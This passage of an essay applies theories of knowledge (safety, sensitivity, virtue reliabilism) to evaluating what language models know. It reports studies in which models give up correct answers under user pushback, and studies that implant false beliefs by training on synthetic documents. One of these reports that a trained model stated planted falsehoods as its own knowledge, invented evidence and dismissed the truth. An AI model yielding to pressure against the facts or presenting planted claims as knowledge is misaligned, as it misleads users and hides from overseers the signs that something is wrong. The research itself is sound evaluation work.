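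Part of this gap could come from models guessing a country where people speak the language of the question. A model that does this will often say "Saudi Arabia" when asked in Arabic, and so get Al Shashai right without knowing anything about him. Such guessing can't explain most of Llama-3-70B's correct answers, since the model was also right about 90% of the time in other languages. But it does make a correct answer in the local language weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems.

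### Answers under pressure

A model may give the same answer under every wording and still change it when a user disagrees. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested eight small models on 1,500 factual questions and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly in two wordings. They then argued for one false answer in up to four messages, beginning with a contradiction and ending with an appeal to authority. The models switched to the false answer in 51.7% to 95.9% of cases, depending on the model.

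Correct answers to two wordings of a question therefore did not reliably predict whether these models would later accept a false answer. The models could still produce the right answers, however. Llama 3.2 3B accepted the false answer in 95.8% of cases, and afterward it answered correctly only 8% of the time in the same conversation but 89% of the time in a new one. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accepted the false answer almost as often, but was right every time when asked again in the same conversation.

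The wording of the pressure also mattered. Dutta and colleagues wrote 12 other one-message challenges and tried them on three of the models. On average, these succeeded 13 to 29 percentage points less often than the standard challenge. An evaluator who reports that a model gives in under pressure should therefore say exactly what the pressure was.

### Graded belief stability

Paraphrase tests examine one belief at a time. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) instead measures how well a belief fits with the model's other beliefs. If a model rates "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" as equally probable, but also rates the competing claim "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

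Their measure builds on a theory by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, on which a belief should remain probable when the believer takes into account anything else they don't reject. Dies and colleagues turn this into a score between 0 and 1. For a believed statement P,

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here x ranges over the other statements in the test set that the model believes or is undecided about, Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for belief. If there are 200 such statements and Pr(P | x) stays above t for 176 of them, the stability of P is 176/200, or 0.88.

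Dies and colleagues get these probabilities from a probe rather than by asking the model. The probe is a separate classifier trained on the model's internal activity as it processes a statement. It outputs the probabilities that the model treats the statement as true, false or neither. If "true" is the most probable, the statement counts as a belief. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs. To estimate Pr(P | x), they run the probe on the sentence "Given x, P."

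They measured this in 12 open-weight models, using statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. Beliefs about cities were the most stable, with a typical average of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in stability, so measuring stability adds information that a simple estimate of confidence lacks.

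Next they tested whether stability predicts how models behave. They paired beliefs that had nearly the same probability but different stability, asked the model whether each statement was true, and then challenged its answer three times. After each challenge they recorded how far the probability of the original answer had moved, up or down. On average, it moved more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic.

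The pattern is fairly consistent, but the effect is small. The median difference in movement was between 1 and 3 percentage points, depending on the topic. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations, and entirely below zero in one. The scores also depend on the probe and the method for estimating conditional probabilities, so a stability of 0.88 doesn't mean the same thing in every study. For now, the measure is better suited to comparing beliefs within one study than to deciding which benchmark answers count as knowledge.

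### What consistency can't show

A model can be consistent and wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.5's answers looked consistent but were incorrect in 5.3% of the paraphrase tests, and Claude Opus 4.5's in 6.4%. Across languages, the rates were 4.0% and 4.3%. Strict accuracy avoids this problem because it compares every answer with a reference answer. But people often want to use consistency when they have no reference answer, and then a repeated mistake looks the same as knowledge. Dies and colleagues similarly note that a false belief that resists all contrary evidence would be very stable by their measure.

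Inconsistency doesn't always mean ignorance either. A model that can say in Arabic where Al Shashai is from has probably learned the fact, even if it can't retrieve it in English. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen inside a model. The model's later layers increasingly favored the correct answer when it processed the original question, but shifted toward a wrong one when it processed an equivalent paraphrase. The user gets a wrong answer whether the model never learned the fact or failed to retrieve it, but the difference matters to a developer because adding the fact to the training data again may not help a model that already has it.

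Sometimes the grader is at fault. Dutta and colleagues looked at eight cases in which a DeepSeek model apparently failed to recover the right answer in a new conversation. In three of them, the model gave the right answer in a full sentence, but their strict grader rejected it because it accepted only a name. If one wording of a question tends to produce a short answer and another a full sentence, such a grader can make a consistent model look inconsistent.

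Stability can also come from a fixed bias, or from an answer that leaked into the training data. The model that names the capital as every painter's birthplace gets perfect strict accuracy on any painter who was born there. More paraphrases won't expose the shortcut, because they are all about the same painter and have the same correct answer.

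## Sensitivity, and tests that change the facts

To expose a model that names the capital as every painter's birthplace, an evaluator has to find out what the model would say if the painter had been born somewhere else. Robert Nozick built a theory of knowledge around this kind of question in 1981. He argued that a belief is knowledge only if it is sensitive, meaning that the person would not hold it if it were false.

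The woman who reads noon off a stopped clock fails this test, because she would have believed it was noon whatever the time. Sensitivity also explains the lottery case simply. If your ticket had won, the odds would have been just as long, so you would still have concluded that it lost. But newspaper readers would have seen a different number and believed something different. Safety theorists have to argue about whether a winning draw counts as a close case, but sensitivity doesn't depend on how close it is.

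### Nozick's two conditions

According to Nozick, someone who knows that p has a true belief in p, formed by some method M, that meets two further conditions:

- Sensitivity: if p were false and the person used M to find out whether p, they would not believe p by M.
- Adherence: if p were true and the person used M to find out whether p, they would believe p by M.

Philosophers usually test sensitivity by checking whether the person still believes p in the closest possible world where p is false. Because p is already true, testing adherence means changing other conditions slightly while keeping p true, and checking whether the person would still believe it. An answer of "June 24" that alternates with "I don't know" can be safe, but it fails adherence. Repeating and rewording a question therefore test adherence as well as safety.

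Nozick included the method because of an example about a grandmother. Her grandson visits, and she sees that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have told her he was well to spare her the upset, and she would have believed them. Yet she clearly knows he is well, because she is looking at him. Her false belief would have come from her relatives, not from her eyes. If we hold the method fixed, we suppose instead that she saw him while he was ill, and then she would have noticed.

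### How sensitivity differs from safety

Sensitivity ("if it were false, she wouldn't believe it") and safety ("if she believed it, it would be true") are different conditions, though they sound equivalent. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A", but this rule doesn't hold for statements about what would have happened. Sensitivity depends on the closest situation in which the belief is false, however remote, while safety depends on every close situation and on no remote ones.

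A belief can therefore be safe without being sensitive. In an example from Ernest Sosa, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment building and a few moments later believes that it is in the basement. The chute is well maintained and has never failed, so he could not easily be wrong. But if the bag had snagged on the way down, he would still have believed it was in the basement.

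A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. Suppose a mother concludes that her son is at home because his black shoes are in the hall. He nearly always wears them when he goes out, so in the closest situation where he is out, the shoes are gone and she doesn't believe he is home. This makes her belief sensitive. But he sometimes goes out in sandals, and he could easily have done so today. She would then have been wrong, so her belief is unsafe by a strict standard.

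### Objections to sensitivity

Most people would say Ernie knows where the rubbish is. If he doesn't, it is hard to see how anyone could know things by relying on past experience. Some defenders of sensitivity, including Kelly Becker and Sherrilyn Roush, reply that Ernie knows only that the bag is very likely in the basement. Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, finds this implausible because we ordinarily think we know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not just that it very likely will.

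Another objection is that requiring sensitivity conflicts with closure, the principle that if you know something and correctly deduce something else from it, you know that too. Nozick accepted that closure fails. On his account, you can know that you have hands without knowing that you aren't a handless brain in a vat, because if you were one, you would still believe you weren't.

Saul Kripke showed that the failures aren't limited to such exotic cases. In his version of the barn case, Henry again sees the only real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. The barn is red, nobody can paint the fakes red, and a white fake would stand in the barn's place if it weren't there. Henry's belief that he sees a red barn is sensitive, because a white fake would not have given him that belief. But his belief that he sees a barn is not sensitive, because the fake would have fooled him. By this test,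 Henry would therefore know that there is a red barn in front of him but not that there is a barn, which is absurd.

Several philosophers, including Fred Adams, Murray Clarke and Tim Black, reply that sensitivity is compatible with closure if we pay enough attention to methods. One could say, for example, that Henry recognizes the barn by recognizing it as a red barn. A white fake would not have led him, by that method, to believe that he saw a barn or that he saw a red barn, so both beliefs are sensitive. But this works only if we describe his method narrowly, which brings back the generality problem.

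Black and Peter Murphy also proposed a weaker condition, under which you can know something without believing it sensitively if something else you know implies it. For example, you know your car is in the parking lot, which implies that nobody has stolen it, so you also know that nobody has stolen it. As Zhao points out, this doesn't help Ernie, because the chute's perfect record makes it likely that the bag arrived but doesn't imply it.

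Zhao's own objection is that holding the method fixed doesn't rescue sensitivity, because there are two ways to do it and each gives a wrong result. One way is to consider the closest world where p is false and the person uses the same method. Ernie's method includes seeing the bag go down the chute, so in that world the bag snags. He still believes it is in the basement, so we have to deny that he knows it in the actual case.

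We could instead consider the closest world where p is false, whatever method the person uses there, and count the belief as insensitive only if they still hold it by the original method. Ernie's belief then counts as sensitive, because in the closest such world he probably never dropped the bag, perhaps because the chute was closed for maintenance. But this test gives the wrong result if we change the grandmother's case so that her eyesight is too poor to tell a sick person from a healthy one. Had her grandson been ill, her relatives would have reassured her and she would not have relied on her eyes. Her belief therefore counts as sensitive, even though she is right only by luck.

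If this is correct, sensitivity can't be part of a definition of knowledge that works in every case. An evaluator can still use it, because the evaluator decides which method to test. A sensible test changes the fact and then has the model answer by the same method as before. This version detects the grandmother's poor eyesight, but some reasonable predictions, like Ernie's, will fail it.

### From the world to the answer

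Suppose Mohammed Racim had been born on June 25. A trained model would still output June 24, because changing the fact can't change what the model has already learned. If the method is just asking this trained model, none of its memorized answers are sensitive.

That is too strict. If Racim had been born a day later, the museum catalogs and encyclopedias would presumably have given the later date, and the model trained on them would now answer June 25. The sensitivity condition makes sense for a model only if it covers the whole route from the event, through the records and the training text, to the answer. People who learn a birthday from a catalog depend on a similar route.

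*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) calls this kind of inherited influence "derivative answerability" and contrasts it with "live answerability", where a new discrepancy can still affect what a system produces. A laboratory that reports 3.2 mg of lead in a sample can check its instrument against standards. A model may produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. Even if both are right, only the laboratory's statement would have changed if the sample had contained more lead. Giving a model a search tool or a sensor adds live answerability, but only for the questions that the tool can answer.

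The route from fact to answer can also fail before the model is involved. A careless editor could make up June 24 as Racim's birthday for an encyclopedia entry and happen to be right, and every other website could copy it. A model trained on those pages would give that date however the question was worded, so it would pass any consistency test. But it would have given the same date if Racim had been born in March.

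An answer memorized from a leaked benchmark, by contrast, can be sensitive. If Racim's birthday had been June 25, a careful benchmark maker would have put June 25 in the answer key, and a model that memorized the key would have output June 25.

Nobody can change Racim's birthday and train the model again in the resulting world. Evaluators can only change some part of the route:

| Test | What changes | What it covers |
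|---|---|---|
| Altered document | A text the model reads with the question | From the document to the answer |
| Near-identical question | The question and its correct answer | Whether the model can tell similar cases apart |
| Facts that changed over time | The world, and later the training text | The whole route |
| Training on an altered fact | Part of the training text | From the training text to the answer |

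### Altering a document

The easiest thing to change is a document that the model reads with the question. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and put one false sentence before each. One said that David Nutter directed the film *Supercock*, which Gus Trikonis directed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%, DeepSeek V3 about 96% and Llama 4 Maverick about 85%.

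These results may reflect how the models understood the task more than what they knew. In a further test with 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, and all five followed the false sentence essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 6.1% of the questions, Claude on 7.6% and Gemini on 11.8%. Llama still followed it on 50.6% and DeepSeek on 70.8%. So the three commercial models could usually ignore the false sentence, but unless told to, they treated it as the source they should answer from.

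The grandmother example shows why changing the document is a poor test of what a model remembers. Recalling a film's director and reading the name in the prompt are different methods. Changing the document shows how the model would answer if told something different, much as asking about the relatives' reassurances shows what the grandmother would believe if she hadn't seen her grandson.

The test comes much closer to measuring sensitivity when a system is supposed to answer from documents. Suppose a company's assistant looks up delivery dates in a database that staff update whenever a date changes. If changing a date in the database changes the assistant's answer, a change to the real delivery date would usually change the answer too. The test leaves out only whether the database matches the real dates, which the company can check separately.

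The result also depends on how carefully the evaluator alters the text. Jeripity Venkata compares two experiments with seemingly contradictory results. Longpre and colleagues swapped the correct name in a passage for a wrong one, and models kept their original answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. A likely reason is that the rest of a passage still fits the original name after a swap. If a biography of Racim gives a new birth year but still has him turning 20 in 1916, a model may reject the new year just because the dates conflict.

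### Asking a near-identical question

An evaluator can avoid false documents by asking a very similar question that has a different correct answer. This is the natural choice for mathematics, where sensitivity doesn't make much sense. Since we can't ask what Mathema would have believed if 12 × 13 were not 156, we can give her broken calculator 12 × 14 instead.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered 279 of the hardest problems in a well-known set of competition problems, producing simple and hard versions. The original way of solving the problem still worked in the simple versions but not in the hard ones. The simple versions served as a control, because without them a lower score on the hard versions might only mean that any unfamiliar problem is harder. Every model did worse on the hard versions, and many errors came from applying a memorized technique without checking whether it still fit. Showing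 the models the original problem and its solution could make this worse.

Other tests found the same pattern in simpler problems. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) paired 158 text problems, mostly at elementary school level, with versions that changed one small condition, and reported a gap of about 60% between the leading models' scores on the two sets. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) made 149 variations of 25 famous logic puzzles. The eleven models it tested were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the variations, often repeating the famous solution where it no longer applied.

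Newer models may have narrowed these gaps, but the problem remained in 2026. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on genuine riddles and on questions that look like riddles but call for a literal answer. The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the lookalikes. To check for memorization, the researchers gave the models the first 40% of each riddle and asked for the rest. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and those that had memorized more riddles tended to solve more of them. With only nine models, this correlation can't rule out that better models simply do both well.

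Factual questions can work the same way. To test the model that always names the capital, an evaluator could pair each painter born there with a similar painter born elsewhere, and give credit only if the model gets both right. That model would score zero, even if 90% of the painters in the original benchmark came from the capital. A model that has learned 90% of the birthplaces in each group would get about 81% of the pairs right. The painters in each pair should be about equally well known, because otherwise a low score might only show that the model knows less about obscure people.

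This test is closer to Williamson's version of safety, which counts errors about similar matters. It isn't strictly a test of sensitivity, because it doesn't measure what the model would believe about Racim if the facts were different. But it has the practical advantage that every correct answer is true, so no model loses points for refusing to believe something false.

### Facts that change over time

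Some facts change without the evaluator's intervention. For example, a company appoints a new chief executive, journalists report it, and developers train their next models on the reports. An evaluator can then ask an older and a newer model who runs the company. If the older model names the former executive and the newer one names the successor, the change at the company has affected the answer through the reporting and the training. Of the four tests, this comes closest to what Nozick had in mind.

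This test works only for facts that change, so it can't be used for birthdays. The two models may also differ in size and training method, so a single changed answer is weak evidence, and an evaluator would need many changed facts, along with unchanged ones for comparison. Old information also stays on the web. The former executive may have ten years of press coverage and the successor two months. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that when claims in the training data conflict, models tend to favor the more frequent one. A model may therefore give the old answer even though it trained on the new one.

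Models may also treat contrary evidence differently when a fact is the kind that changes. In a 2024 experiment by Marjanović and colleagues, which included changeable and disputed facts, changeability was a better predictor than the subject's popularity of how far models resisted a contradicting document. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect by counting how often people had edited each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, but the edits predicted nothing. However, most of those questions were about settled matters, such as who directed a film, where an edit rarely means that the fact has changed.

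If the executive changes after a model's training ends, the model is in the same position as Ernie. Its training data is good evidence that last year's executive still runs the company, but it would give the same answer whether or not the executive had changed. Without a live source, the best it can do is date its answer or add that the answer may have changed. Models sometimes do this. When Slocum and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B open-ended questions about events after its training data ended, it declined to answer about half the time on those grounds.

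### Training on an altered fact

Developers can also change what a model learns. Slocum and colleagues took 24 false claims, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and trained a separate version of Llama 3.3 70B on each one. For each claim, a language model wrote a detailed description of a world where the claim was true, then about 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the trained model wouldn't bring up the claim's topic in unrelated conversations.

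They then tested whether the model treated the claim as knowledge or only repeated it. They looked at three things:

- Generality: whether the model used the claim when it mattered indirectly, for example in writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness: whether the model kept to the claim when told that its training had included something false, or when another model argued against it for four turns.
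- Internal representation: whether classifiers trained on the model's internal activity treated the claim as true.

Most of the plausible claims passed. The models used them in related tasks and defended them in arguments with details from the invented documents. Models given a claim only in a prompt also used it readily, but often gave it up under pressure. In a separate test with Qwen 3 32B, up to about 1,200 tokens (word pieces) of critical thinking hardly reduced belief in the false claims.

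Claims that contradicted basic science were more fragile. The model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained classifiers specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, as well as three of the five about earlier events.

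This test covers more of the route than altering a document does, because the changed text has to pass through training. It suggests that if the texts about a plausible fact had been different, the model would have held a different belief, in the same way it holds its other beliefs. The test still differs from a real counterfactual in two ways. First, if cakes really baked best at 450°F, nearly every cookbook would say so, whereas this model had already read the normal advice many times. Second, the test can't show whether the texts would have been different if the facts had been, which is the part of the route that distinguishes a museum catalog from an editor's invention.

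The method would also be impractical for a benchmark with thousands of questions, because each one would require generating tens of thousands of documents. A developer could still test a small sample to learn how a type of fact gets into a model.

### Tracking text and tracking truth

Three of the four tests do not penalize a model that adopts whatever claims its text contains, and two of them, the altered document and the altered training text, reward it. Such a model would change its answer every time the evaluator changed the text, and it would score just as well when the new text was false.

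Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, came close to building a model like this for safety tests that require a model to believe something false about its situation. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

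When the original model went along with a false fact in the tag, it almost always named the prompt as its source, so a user could decide whether to trust the claim. The trained model often stated the same claim as its own knowledge, invented evidence for it, and dismissed the truth as outdated. Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. With a false fact in the tag, the original model's activity pointed toward words such as "false" and "wrong" much more than the trained model's did. Training had made the model better at following the text, but it had also reduced the visible and internal signs that something was wrong.

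A fair test therefore has to include good reasons to change an answer and bad ones, and reward the difference. One simple score is

D = Pr(change | good evidence) − Pr(change | bad evidence)

where each term is the share of cases in which the model gives up its answer for the one the evidence supports. A model that follows every text scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does a model that never changes its mind. One that accepts 95% of well-supported corrections and 20% of unsupported ones scores 0.75.

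False evidence can still be a good reason to doubt something true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson in which a professor sees a student, Tom Grabit, steal a library book. Tom's mother has said that Tom was far away and that his identical twin was in the library, but she is delusional and the twin doesn't exist. A professor who heard her statement and didn't know this could reasonably doubt what he saw. Similarly, a model that gives up the right answer because a carefully forged museum catalog contradicts it may not have judged badly. Evaluators should make bad evidence recognizably bad, for example by giving it no source, an unreliable source or an internal contradiction. Otherwise the model would have to detect a flaw that nobody could detect from the text.

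A model that reacts to signs of reliability may still be wrong. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), which examines how models respond to conflicting evidence, warns against treating such reactions as a measure of factual correctness. It adds that someone who understands these reactions could steer a model with misleading descriptions of sources.

Resistance should also depend on what the model already knows. A model that guessed June 24 has no reason to keep that answer when a document gives another date, but a model that learned the date from several sources does. Jeripity Venkata found some evidence of this. When GPT-5.5 read the false sentence after giving its own answer earlier in the conversation, it switched to the false answer on 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about well-known ones. When told to use its own knowledge, Claude followed the false sentence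 on 11.8% of questions about obscure subjects and none about well-known ones.

But having originally answered correctly made little difference. In another version, the prompt reminded the models of their earlier answers before giving the false sentence. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence on 98.2% of the questions it had originally answered correctly and 98.3% of those it had got wrong. Only Llama was significantly more likely to defend a correct answer. It followed the sentence on 56.6% of the questions it had got right and 83.0% of those it had got wrong. Every inserted sentence was false, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have accepted true corrections more readily than false ones.

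In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested both directions by giving models the same conflicts with different instructions. They counted an answer as a model's belief only if the model gave it under every wording and rejected the alternatives. They then gave the model passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. If a model believed that an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction might attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an absurd one to a dance party.

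When told to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 chose its original answer 89.2% of the time after an agreeing passage, 71.8% after an absurd one and 33.7% after a plausible one. It resisted absurd passages better than plausible ones, but ignored the instruction too often in both cases. Some of the plausible passages may have been right, since the researchers took them from questions with more than one acceptable answer, so the 33.7% measures how firmly the model kept its beliefs, not how often it was correct. When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 made the opposite error, scoring about 31 points lower when the passage was absurd than when it agreed with the model's belief.

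Sun and colleagues also compared adding an explanation to a passage with repeating the passage several times. When the task was to follow the passage, repetition worked about as well as the explanation or better. This is a clear sign that the models were tracking the text. A second copy of a document adds no information about Phobos, so a reader who wanted to know how the grooves formed would ignore it.

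Even a model that changes its answer for the right reason may misjudge how strong the evidence is. Someone who has seen 3 heads in 4 flips of a bent coin and someone who has seen 300 in 400 would both estimate a 75% chance of heads. After four more tails, the observed share of heads falls to about 38% for the first person but only to about 74% for the second. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested nine open-weight models and found that the form of the evidence, such as a record of outcomes or a stated rate, affected how they responded to later evidence, even when the amount of evidence was the same. The largest models were no better than the smallest. The paper concludes that checking the current answer is not enough to test an implanted belief, and that an evaluator also has to add new evidence and see how the model responds.

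Altered facts also make grading harder. The answer that counts as correct is false in the real world, so a language model acting as grader may mark it wrong. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a passage says most toothaches are treatable at home and recommends sandpaper and motor oil. The tested model repeated the passage, as instructed, but GPT-4o marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 responses, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less often than the humans agreed with one another. Aggarwal and colleagues had a similar problem with a different grader when they told models that famous people came from the wrong countries. Near-identical questions with real answers avoid this problem, and so do facts that have actually changed.

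## Competence as a condition on knowledge

Safety and sensitivity depend on what someone would have believed in other situations. Virtue reliabilists instead look at why the person's actual belief is true. On this view, a person knows something if their belief is true because of their own reliable competence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* gives vision, introspection and memory as typical examples of such competences.

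In 3:16 AM's *the virtue epistemologist*, Ernest Sosa explains the idea with an archer named Diana. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Suppose one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because the arrow hit the target thanks to the second gust. Sosa holds that a belief is knowledge when it is apt.

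The model that dates the births of George Frederic Watts and Ellen Terry three years too late is in much the same position. It competently subtracts one year from the other and gets 30, the right age gap. But the answer is right only because the second mistake cancels the first, just as the second gust cancelled the first. An evaluator has to find that the model's skill is the reason the answer is right, not only that the model used a real skill along the way.

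### Success that earns credit

John Greco argues that when we say people know something, we give them credit for getting it right, much as we credit a professional basketball player for making a long shot but not a beginner whose wild throw happens to go in. He thinks people deserve this credit when their reliable abilities are the most important part of the explanation for their true belief. This would explain why Smith doesn't know about the coins. It would also explain why knowledge seems better than a lucky true belief, since we value a skillful basket more than a lucky one.

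Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, objects with the example of Morris, who has just arrived at a train station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passerby has lived in the city all her life and tells him it is two blocks east, and he believes her. Morris seems to know where the tower is, but he is right mainly because of what the passerby knows about Chicago rather than any ability of his own.

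The case of Henry, who is looking at the one real barn among the fakes, poses the opposite problem. His good eyesight explains most of why he is right, but the usual verdict is that he doesn't know. Lackey argues that no standard of credit gives the usual verdict on both men, that Morris knows and Henry doesn't, because any standard strict enough to exclude Henry also excludes Morris. She thinks the two differ mainly in their surroundings, which are good for forming true beliefs in Morris's case and bad in Henry's, and that neither man deserves credit or blame for that.

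Wayne Riggs replies that Morris doesn't know, because unquestioningly believing a random stranger is a terrible way to form beliefs. Greco thinks Morris does know and deserves credit for it, because a good listener can tell reliable speakers from unreliable ones and people can share the credit for a success. Lackey agrees that Morris would have avoided someone who was obviously drunk. But that doesn't explain why he is right about the tower's exact location, and he couldn't have told an honest resident from a convincing liar. If knowledge required that ability, you couldn't learn the name of the woman next to you on a plane by asking her.

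In *Two problems of easy credit*, Riggs separates credit as praise from credit as attributability. A success can be attributable to you even if it was too easy to deserve praise. This distinction helps with simple cases, such as seeing what is right in front of you. Someone who uses it to argue that Morris has knowledge still has to show that Morris's true belief is attributable to him and not just to the passerby.

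Sosa accepts that Henry knows, at least in a basic sense, because a shot can be apt even if a gust of wind could easily have spoiled it. Others argue that Henry lacks the relevant ability, which would be telling barns from fakes in this area. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, replies with the example of a pianist playing in a room that could flood at any moment. She couldn't play underwater, but she isn't underwater, so she is using her ordinary ability to play the piano, just as Henry is using his ordinary ability to recognize barns.

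A language model is in Morris's position with nearly every fact it has learned. Other people established when Mohammed Racim was born, and the model was trained on what they wrote. If its own abilities had to be the main reason it was right, it couldn't know any of these facts, and most people wouldn't know much history either. A more reasonable condition would require a smaller contribution from the model, such as retaining the date reliably and giving it instead of wrong dates from worse sources.

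A model with a search tool can also end up in Henry's position. Suppose nine of the first ten search results give the wrong birthday, and the model happens to open the one that is right. It deserves some credit for reading the page correctly. But if it had read any of the other nine with the same skill, it would have answered wrongly, so a user would be unwise to rely on the model for similar questions.

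### A thermometer that is always right

Pritchard's example of Temp shows why safety alone isn't enough for knowledge. Temp judges the temperature of a room by looking at a thermometer, which is broken and gives readings that go up and down at random. But whenever he looks at it, someone hidden in the room adjusts the heating to match the reading, so he is always right.

Temp's beliefs are safe, and we would never find a mistake however often we compared them with the real temperature. Yet he doesn't seem to know how warm the room is. The room is at 20 degrees because the thermometer shows 20, when a working thermometer's reading would depend on the room's temperature. Pritchard says that Temp's beliefs therefore have the wrong "direction of fit" with the facts. He argues that no condition requiring beliefs to match the facts in similar situations could exclude this case, because the match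 is already perfect.

Another of Pritchard's examples is Alvin, who has a brain lesion that makes him believe he has a brain lesion. Anyone who forms the belief this way is right, but not because of any ability to detect lesions. For Pritchard, a way of forming beliefs counts as an ability only if it is reliable and fits in with the person's other ways of forming beliefs, and the effect of Alvin's lesion doesn't fit in with the rest of his thinking.

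As Carter, in *A Problem for Pritchard’s Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, recounts, Pritchard defended an account based only on safety in 2005 and later gave it up. On the new account, someone knows something if their true belief is safe and their success is "to a significant degree" creditable to their own abilities. This is less than Greco asks for, so Morris can know where the tower is. Pritchard's two conditions give these results:

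| Case | Is the belief safe? | Does it come from ability? | Is it knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry sees the only real barn | No | Yes | No |
| A ticket holder infers from the odds that the ticket lost | No | Arguably | No |
| Temp reads the broken thermometer | Yes | No | No |
| Morris believes the passerby | Yes | To a significant degree | Yes |
| Ernie believes the rubbish is in the basement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

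Morris does not obviously contribute more than Temp. Temp reads the dial correctly and has no reason to think it is broken, while Morris asks a sensible-looking adult and understands the reply. "Significant" is too vague to separate them. Their helpers differ more clearly. The passerby says "two blocks east" because the tower is there, but the hidden helper changes the room to suit the thermometer. If this difference explains the different verdicts, knowledge depends on how the fact leads to the belief, and not only on how much credit the believer deserves.

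Pritchard also points out that a "reliable informant" can mean either someone with a reliable ability or someone whose information won't mislead you. A colleague who knew about the helper could sensibly ask Temp how warm the room was, but it would be a mistake to buy the same kind of thermometer because of Temp's perfect record. Someone choosing a model by its benchmark score is more like the buyer, since they want to use the model where there may be no such helper.

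### Which process produced the answer?

Any account of knowledge that requires a reliable ability has to specify which ability to assess. In 1998, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman described a man who looks out of a window and correctly believes there is a maple tree outside. He is using his eyesight, which is generally reliable. He is also classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, which may be more or less reliable than eyesight in general. And since a window pane is solid, he is identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people usually can't do. All three descriptions are true of how he formed his belief, but the abilities they describe differ greatly in reliability. This is called the generality problem, and safety theorists also face it when they describe the method used to form a belief.

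Suppose a model correctly gives Racim's birthday. We could describe what it did in any of these ways, with made-up figures for how often each process gives a correct answer:

| Description of the process | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answering a factual question | 60% |
| Answering a question about art | 70% |
| Giving an artist's birthday | 25% |
| Recalling a birthday that appeared often in the training text | 95% |
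| Answering this question in this wording | 100% |

The model's answer is the same in every row, but it looks like a lucky guess under the third description and like solid knowledge under the fourth.

"Stating a fact" is too broad a description of what a model is doing to give a useful estimate of its reliability. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) manually checked 700 sentences from models' answers to factual questions. They also counted how often each sentence's subject and object appeared near each other in a large collection of text. When the two never appeared together, 24% of the sentences were correct, compared with 81% when they appeared together at least 20 times.

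Treating the whole network as the process has the same problem, because it assigns the same reliability to answers about the capital of France and the birthday of an obscure painter. Dividing questions by topic is better, but a topic still mixes facts that appear hundreds of times in a model's training data with facts that never appear there.

Some reliabilists would look for the psychological mechanism that produced the belief. In a model, this could be a pathway that retrieves facts about a person named in the question. Of the available descriptions, this is the closest to what virtue reliabilists mean by a competence, and researchers can examine a model's internal workings more directly than a person's. But finding the mechanism may not settle how reliable the answer was, because the same mechanism could be highly reliable for famous people's birthdays and unreliable for everyone else's.

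If the process is described very narrowly, such as "answering this question in this wording", every stable correct answer counts as competent, much as a narrow description can make any true belief count as safe. A developer could also make a model look more competent than it is by describing the process as "answering questions from this benchmark".

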